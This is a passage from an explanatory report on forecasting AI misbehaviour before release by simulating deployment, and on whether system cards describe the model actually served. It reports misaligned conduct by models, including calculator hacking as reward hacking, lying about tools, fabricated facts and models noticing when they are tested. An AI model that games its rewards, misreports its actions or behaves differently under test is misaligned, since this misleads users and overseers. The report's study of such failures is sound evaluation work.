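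The paper reports that the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would not have had.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses the old model's failure rates as the forecast for the new one. The second uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which cover nine of the 20 categories. Like the tests in the GPT-5 addendum, these are real prompts from cases that earlier models handled badly. To convert scores on these prompts to rates in ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line to each category's results for three earlier models.

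### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. In the nine categories that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

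Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. Every model had a perfect score there, so the scores could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the challenging prompts on 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. Counting the ties as misses is still reasonable, because a test that every model passes gives no warning. But part of the overall gap comes from the weakness of that one test, and not only from the strength of the simulation. When small changes are included too, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts on 16 of 27.

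### Predicting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across the 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the results. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. The correlation calculated from the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

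The table shows seven of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns are calculated.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of forecast | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
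| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A developer who had relied on GPT-5.2's record would have had no warning of the increase.

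Overall, though, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. The registered test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the results. If K of N replies are bad and the forecast rate is p, the score per reply is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so there is no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall. This is not evidence that the two methods are equally good, either. A large error in a common category weighs heavily in the average, and fabricated facts alone cost the simulation more than its whole deficit.

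The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group because large changes matter most for safety. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

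The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results. One of those corrections made the older method stronger. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts filed before the release.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content. When deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, and the person reading the forecast cannot tell at the time that it is too low.

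### The calculator error

The largest miss was a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1. When a user asked for a calculation, the model sometimes typed it into its browser tool and behaved as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. It probably does little harm by itself, but it misleads the user about what the model did. OpenAI regards it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

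GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, more than three times the old rate. In a sample of 700,000 replies, the predicted rate would produce about 12 cases and the actual rate about 246, a gap that chance cannot explain.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

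r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The first bracket compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in real use, on the same kind of conversation. If it differs from 1, the simulated environment is unrealistic. The second bracket keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations, so it measures how much people's use changed between the two models. The two effects can also cancel out. If the environment halved a rate and the change in use doubled it, the forecast would be perfect by luck.

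For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold underestimate of calculator hacking. They suspect the main fault was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed this.

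That is encouraging, since a developer can improve its software but cannot control what people will ask next month. But changes in use still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt, whose effect the researchers could not separate out. The most recent conversations may therefore make the best prefixes, and a rate on a system card can become outdated before the developer replaces the model.

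### Finding new kinds of failure

Researchers can forecast a failure's rate only after someone has named the failure. The audit in the third step is meant to find failures that nobody has named yet. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models, and their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found it before release. The audit could detect this habit even though the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, which did not have it.

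This is one success, with a fairly common behaviour that everybody already knew about when the audit was run. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases. But the conclusion depends on the audit never overlooking a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and the researchers have not shown this.

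### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and ordinary use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of items in every group of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were obvious clues.

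Coding agents are harder to simulate. An agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. It mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

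### Public conversations as a substitute

The researchers repeated the test with WildChat, the public collection on which Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors, to see what outsiders could do without OpenAI's private data. WildChat's users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats released. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

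Forecasts from WildChat were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were also right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These are useful results for conversations two or three years old. But an outsider with this data could estimate only roughly how common a failure is, and would often pick the wrong model as the safer of the two.

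Outsiders also cannot see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which helps graders recognise deception. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar analysis with more models. They found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate to its rate in real use, although the WildChat conversations were older than the model.

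The forecasts were much worse for six categories linked to long tasks and tools, such as claiming to have finished work. Two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting. According to the post, the errors in these six categories were about 37 times those in the others, which is hard to reconcile with its average of 3.6-fold for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, unless the two figures use different kinds of average.

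Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which do not share their private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.97.

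It is not clear what the rankings measure. Petri looks for serious faults such as deception and resistance to oversight, which ordinary chats should rarely provoke. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly reflect general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but OpenAI made that judge too.

A deployer's own records, if it has them, are a better source than WildChat. With its patients' permission, the clinic in the earlier example could replay their questions whenever it retrained its model or the developer released a new base model. The sample would be small, but it would contain the questions that the clinic's patients ask.

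### Failures that the simulation can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million replies has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, so red-teaming is still necessary.

Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with a new ability. If X is the first model that can make purchases, few of Y's users will have asked it to buy anything. Williams and colleagues tested only models in the GPT-5 series, and warn against assuming the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

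Harms that develop over a long conversation are also hard to forecast this way. A prefix can come from the middle of an exchange like Allan Brooks's, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. A new model that questions a strange belief at the start might prevent the rest of the conversation, and a more flattering one might lead more users into such exchanges, but replacing a single reply captures neither effect. This could be one reason GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as predicted, though the unrealistic environment could also explain it.

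A forecast can appear accurate even when the grader is wrong, because the same grader labels the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all cases in both, the forecast will look perfect, but the true rate will be twice as high. Category definitions also limit which failures are counted. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model's own chain of thought indicates are untrue. An invented court case would not count without such a sign, even if it harmed a lawyer who relied on it.

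Sycophancy is not among the 20 categories, so if OpenAI had replayed old conversations before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it would still have needed a grader for flattery or an audit that detected it. With either one, the simulation would have had an advantage over the A/B test, because simulation results do not depend on whether users like the replies.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has printed forecasts of this kind in its system cards since March 2026. The table follows the one for harassment, per 100,000 replies.

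| System card | Forecast | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 46.6 | 63.4 in real use, according to Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 56 | OpenAI said that it could not check this fairly |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 8.6 | None in the section on simulation in the GPT-6 Astra card |

The first figure is converted from the GPT-5.4 card, in which OpenAI wrote that 99.9534% of replies would not violate its harassment policy. If the card and the later study measured the same thing, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4. It was closer than the 36.5 that the improved simulation produced in April.

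OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare GPT-5.5's real rates with the April forecasts. It promised to prioritize such checks for later cards.

The same changes make the printed numbers misleading to compare. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same software, it found no significant difference in harassment, even though the last two rows make harassment look more than six times rarer. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in bad replies about mental health. OpenAI did not adjust its significance test for the number of categories, so if it tested ten, it should expect one significant difference by chance.

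The July card includes a useful check of the simulation itself. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer prefixes from its own conversations and compared the results with the model's real record. The median error was 1.2-fold, so the simulated environment was probably fairly realistic by then. This check cannot show whether the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol were right, because people may have used the new model differently.

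In September, the simulation section of the GPT-6 Astra card covered only coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. However, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. On the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only because it was being tested, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

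## Whether published documents describe the model being served

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it knew which model had written each reply. Outsiders usually have only a model name, such as "GPT-5", and a system card that reports tests of one version. The developer may later serve a different version under the same name, so a card that accurately describes the tested version can be wrong about the one in use.

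### How a system changes under an unchanged name

A model's reply depends on more than its weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself, changes to the system around it, and differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Most of the examples in the table come from that paper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the Grok incidents, and the GPT-5 system card describes OpenAI's router.

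| What changes | Effect on replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training alters what the model tends to write | DeepSeek moved one model name through ten releases |
| Numerical precision | Storing each weight with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its answers | Together AI states the number format in which it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b; Groq serves the same weights without stating a format |
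| System prompt | New standing instructions apply to every conversation | Altered prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on X in three incidents in 2025 |
| Filters | One service blocks a reply that another lets through | Microsoft's Azure adds default filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks |
| Routing | A question goes to a stronger or weaker model | ChatGPT's router for GPT-5 keeps learning from signals such as users switching models |

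Developers offer models under snapshot names, which refer to one fixed version, and aliases, which they can point at a newer version. DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows that the alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive releases between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2. The releases came 63 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from 7 to 150 days. A deployer who tested an application through this alias on 21 September 2025 would have been running V3.1-Terminus the next day and V3.2-Exp a week after that, without changing any code.

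In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to yet another model, V4 Flash, and announced that it would retire the alias in July. DeepSeek has also changed which models its more specific names refer to. The name deepseek-v4-flash, which looks like it refers to a fixed version, first referred to a preview, then from 31 July to a retrained model, and from 10 September to V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek published the version and date of each of these updates, so none was silent, and a reader of the log can usually work out which release answered on a given day. The log has at least one error, in the January 2025 entry, which introduces deepseek-reasoner as the new R1 model but then gives that name as the way to call V3. A larger problem is that the entries give scores for skills such as mathematics and coding but no safety evaluations, so a deployer can't tell from the log whether a new release has changed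 the model's risks.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced change to a served model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one company) and recorded these logarithms for the first token of the reply.

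The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The researchers therefore averaged 24 hourly readings and compared them with the next 24. If a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i, and n tokens appear in the readings, the difference is

S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

They counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

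In more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. That count partly reflects which endpoints the team watched, but the rates also differ. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, while those from the other seven companies had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

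The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. With 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

The test cannot distinguish a new system prompt from new hardware, and no company confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a deployer could easily afford one, but the API must return the probabilities the test uses. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, returned them.

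Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a label that OpenAI attached to replies. They first define r(i; c) as the configuration that a user reaches through the name i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, region or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A safety claim about a named model is "bound" only if the name is stable wherever and whenever people will rely on the claim.

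OpenAI's system_fingerprint label was meant to identify the configuration behind a reply. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints by repeatedly sending one prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names. The four dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name.

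Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is a stable reference. They show convincingly that the fingerprint varies, but not that the models' behaviour changed, because different servers or software could also produce different fingerprints. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in one of the same snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between June and December 2025. The two studies cover different months, so they do not contradict each other. One plausible explanation is that the weights stayed fixed while the servers or software running them varied. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint and omitted it from its newer API, so outsiders are losing this evidence, imperfect as it is.

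### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall studied what companies publish instead of trying to detect changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, released in August 2026, covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) with 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Four more questions apply to seven hosting firms, which run models for customers.

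One person scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. This check should catch unsupported or inconsistent scores, but the co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree.

The developers averaged 16.4 of 37 points. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8, although restricted access to Meta's API limited what the rater could check. Two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, which scored 22 of the 35 points available to it. Its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.9% against 62.2%).

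| What the developer does | Developers, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents a model name that stays fixed | 5 |
| States which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Names the fixed snapshot that it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
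| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

Most developers publish safety test results, but readers cannot connect those results to a particular model on the API. The low numbers at the bottom of the table therefore do not mean that developers neglect safety testing.

Eight of the nine developers had changelogs, but these mostly covered launches and prices. Three or four developers documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper gives both numbers in the same sentence), and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven developers with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was running.

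Anthropic was the only developer that named the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall call this only a partial success. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but it does not measure the model that customers use.

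The zero for outside confirmation depends on how strictly one reads the question. A developer passes under the scoring notes if outsiders can connect the model on its API to a published safety evaluation. Anthropic arguably meets that standard, since it tests the released snapshot and gives it a fixed name. No developer meets the stricter standard in the main text, which requires that outsiders be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters all match.

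Contracts may also discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products. It is debatable whether those clauses restrict benchmarking, because a university that tests a model is not obviously building a competitor. In July 2025, however, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of these clauses, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns.

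Documentation is even harder to match to a model when a second company hosts it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. A customer who read only Anthropic's notices would have thought the model was no longer available.

### From the GPT-5 system card to the served model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the safety scores in the GPT-5 system card describe the model a company uses through OpenAI's API. Abraham and Bucknall use this card as their worked example. The auditor would take roughly these steps.

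1. The auditor finds the scores in the card. OpenAI reports them for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, which are labels for members of a model family and not for fixed versions.
2. The auditor looks for a matching model on the API and finds the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card states that the API gives access to the thinking model, and OpenAI published the card on the date in the snapshot's name. The snapshot is therefore probably the tested gpt-5-thinking or something very close to it. But OpenAI does not name the snapshot in the card, so this is a guess.
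3. The auditor sends a request, and the API returns a reply with the model's name. OpenAI supplies that name, and the auditor has no independent way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones from the tests.
4. The auditor repeats a safety test and gets a lower score. The model may have changed, the auditor may have run the test differently, or the difference may be chance.

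The link first breaks at the second step, and OpenAI could repair it by adding one line to the card. OpenAI has the necessary information, since its October 2025 addendum identified the tested versions by date. But the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* of March 2026 again introduces the model under a family label, gpt-5.4-thinking. The break at the third step is harder to repair, because a name alone cannot prove what is running.

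The match between published documents and the model being served is even weaker for ChatGPT. The router sent prompts to either gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Someone who saved a harmful reply from "GPT-5" might therefore not know which model had produced it.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models, such as o3, come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A reader who compares o3's scores in the o3 and GPT-5 cards may be comparing two versions of the model without realising it.

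### Content hashes and their limits

A content hash offers a firmer link. It is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one digit in the file changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

Replicate, one of the seven hosting firms, identifies model versions by hash. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, changes are released as new versions, whether the author has retrained the model, fixed a bug or updated other software the model depends on. Customers can keep using the older versions. A tester can therefore publish a hash with a safety score, and others can later request that exact version. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that it is technically possible to tie test results to the exact model being served. Their score for hosts barely reflects this, since Replicate received three points out of four, as did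 five of the other six firms.

Replicate's hashes do not cover every model a customer may use. The company also maintains more than 100 "official models", including Meta's Llama 3 70B. Replicate's *Official models* describes these as always up to date. Customers call them by name, without specifying a version. This suits people who want improvements automatically, but it makes the name work like an alias.

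A hash also does not cover what a deployer adds, such as a system prompt, a filter or a search service. If the clinic in the earlier example replaced its approved leaflets with a general web search, the model's hash would stay the same, but the answers might become much worse.

Customers also have to trust the host to run the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records a hash can later verify that the served model is identical. But the evaluator can do this only by examining the running model or relying on proof of which model it is. For a closed model such as GPT-5, outsiders cannot even download the file to compute its hash.

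Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method called cryptographic attestation. The model runs inside a protected area of the hardware, which records the weights and settings when they load and signs each answer with a key tied to that record. Any change to the configuration produces a different record, so an auditor can detect the change without seeing the weights. The method needs suitable hardware, a system for managing keys and the developer's cooperation. It also fails if the developer controls every part of the attestation system and is willing to cheat.

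Outsiders can check whether a model has changed, without the developer's cooperation, by sending it the same questions at different times and comparing the answers. This gives only a probability that the model is the same, and a developer that recognised the questions could keep those answers constant while changing everything else. Another approach is to attach to each answer a mathematical proof of which model produced it. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a chatbot.

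### Three triggers for updating documents

A firm link would show readers that a document is out of date, but someone would still have to update it. Disclosure rules often require an update after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence. They do not set thresholds, so the changes and numbers below are invented.

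| Trigger | What sets it off | Invented change | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Extra training on code raises a model's score on a hacking test from 22% to 41% | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in replies to a large, fixed set of prompts | The developer stores the weights with fewer digits, and the share of replies in the requested data format falls from 99% to 96.5% | Update the documentation |
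| Component | A change to a part of the system around the model | The developer adds a line to the system prompt asking the model to match the user's tone, and no test score moves | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is valuable because it does not require anyone to have the right test. If the system prompt changes on Tuesday and users complain of flattery the following week, they can find the change in the log.

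The proposal's capability trigger would probably not have caught OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, since the results on existing tests were good. The drift trigger might have, because the tone of the replies had changed. The component trigger's examples include system prompts, filters, search, routing, tools and computing budgets, but not weights. A developer could therefore retrain a model without having to disclose it, provided the measured changes stayed below the other two thresholds. Adding weights to the list would fix this.

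The thresholds could be hard to set. If a developer checks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an update that changes nothing will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Looser thresholds would reduce false alarms but let small changes accumulate. Suppose the limit for refusals is three percentage points and each of five updates lowers the refusal rate by one point. If the developer compares every version only with the one before it, the rate falls by five points without setting off an alarm. Comparing each version with the last documented one would prevent this.

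One of several objections Abraham and Bucknall raise to their own proposal is that a developer could tune its model to the official test set. Suppose the set contains 500 known prompts and the developer trains on them. If the model still refuses 98% of those prompts, its official result would stay the same even if its refusal rate for similar new requests fell from 98% to 90%.

They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, and expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. In the example, 500 secret prompts would almost certainly reveal the fall, which is more than five standard errors. But testers who use new prompts each time have to run them on both versions, so they need the developer to keep the old version available.

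The two researchers also acknowledge that somebody has to decide which behaviours matter, and that developers will probably resist the cost and the greater exposure to audits. Independent testers would still face contractual restrictions, so the researchers propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. The triggers also suit hosted models best, because once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot log the changes they make.

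Documentation also depends on companies' honesty, particularly for the component trigger. Outsiders can measure drift in a model's replies, but they cannot see whether a company has logged every edit to a system prompt. Cheap monitoring like Chauvin and colleagues' could help by detecting changes on days when the log has no entry.

Deployers can also protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they test model updates before adopting them, as they normally do with other software they depend on. The drift it describes includes lower accuracy, refusals of requests that the model used to accept, and output that other programs can no longer read. Testing works best when the developer offers a fixed snapshot, because the deployer can keep the old version running during the tests. With an alias, users may encounter the new version before the deployer has tested it.

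### Formats for keeping documents current

Developers already have several ways to record changes. They differ mainly in what prompts a revision.

| Format | Who maintains it | What prompts a revision | Whether old versions stay available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | Developer | A launch or another change that the developer chooses to list | Old entries usually stay, even after the model is gone |
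| Addendum to a card | Developer | New results, an update or a correction | Yes, if the original card stays unchanged beside it |
| Periodic risk report | Developer | The calendar | Only if the developer keeps earlier reports online |
| Reward report | The team that designs and runs the system | A change to the system or its goals, or a planned review | The report includes a history of changes |
| Machine-readable card | Developer, possibly with software that fills in fields | Nothing in the format itself, but a release process can require it | Only if the developer stores each version |
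| US draft standard | A consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Agreement among the participants | Drafts carry dates, but the standard does not store developers' cards |

A changelog is quick to update and easy to follow, but an entry can be too short to explain a change in risk. An addendum has room for new safety results but is easier to overlook.

A periodic risk report does not depend on a developer deciding that a change is important enough to mention, but it can be slow. With a report every six months, a change made at a random time would be reported three months later on average, and if the model were updated as often as deepseek-chat, each report would cover about three releases.

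Gilbert, Dean and other researchers proposed reward reports for systems that learn from feedback. A reward report records what the designers want the system to optimise and how that changes. If OpenAI had kept one for GPT-4o, it would have needed to add an entry when it added thumbs-up ratings to the model's training, even though the tests looked good. The entry would have given reviewers a reason to ask whether users reward flattery, though it would not have proved that the change was harmful. Such a report would also reveal details of training that companies often keep secret.

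Machine-readable cards make versions easier to compare. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documents they studied. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings. They recommend that developers also publish their documentation as JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read. A program could then list every field that differs between two versions of a card.

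But documentation with consistent fields can still be out of date. Mamirov and colleagues also built a system that uses three language models to judge how complete a model's documentation is, and it scored 50 models for less than $3. The model's version counts for two of the 100 points and its version history for one, so a thorough card for a model that the developer has since replaced could still score very well.

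The US draft standard is a template that sets out what documentation for datasets and models should contain, and it does not describe any particular model. The September 2025 version is called a "zero draft" because it precedes the formal standards process. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) propose a way to revise the template faster than committees can. Their software compares the template's headings and vocabulary with those of 1.58 million documents on Hugging Face, so that the template can be updated to reflect what developers write.

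This would keep the template current but not the cards that developers had already written with it. Common practice can also be poor, since Rao and colleagues found that most risk sections on the same site were blank. Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to learn from the most downloaded and liked models, which should help, but even the cards for popular models can omit risks that nobody has thought to document.

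Cost is a problem for all these formats. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as static in practice and system cards as costly to maintain. The most practical arrangement may be a changelog that covers every change, plus addenda for changes that set off a capability or drift trigger. The developer would then not have to rewrite a long card for every edit to a system prompt.

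### Developers' practice in late 2026

OpenAI now documents updates to existing models more often than it did for GPT-4o. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for Luna dated 29 October. In September it also added appendices about Sol, Luna and Dots, its agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to the Astra card.

OpenAI has handled old results inconsistently. It replaced Astra's incorrect health scores in the main text, but when it revised some of its alignment tests, it put the new results in an appendix and added a note to the main text. The appendix lets readers compare the old and new results without an archived copy of the card.

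Outside trackers can preserve some of a document's revision history. ConductAtlas, which compares successive versions of companies' web pages, has a copy of the page for the GPT-5.5 card with a note that OpenAI updated the card on 24 April 2026, the day after publication. The update added information on safeguards for the API, which a copy saved on the first day would lack.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub to share measurements on an ongoing basis, whereas system cards describe a model at launch. Such a page can show that a model's scores have changed, but readers could link a score to a served model only if the page also named the snapshot tested.

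DeepSeek still relies on aliases. On 17 October 2026, five weeks after introducing the name deepseek-flash, it moved the name to a new version and also updated its app and website. DeepSeek's log identifies the new version as V4.1-Flash-1017 and lists 11 benchmarks, none of them a safety evaluation.

On 13 November DeepSeek gave developers access to a safety check from its app that reviews users' messages and the model's replies. The check is optional on the API, though DeepSeek tells companies that serve the public to turn it on. Two applications can therefore use the same model name on the same day, one with the check and one without it.

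## Laws on updated documents and incident reports

DeepSeek decides whether its change log mentions safety, and OpenAI decides which updates get a new system card. Laws in the European Union, California and New York limit that freedom for some developers by requiring them to keep documents current and report serious incidents. But most of the information goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

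### The European documentation form

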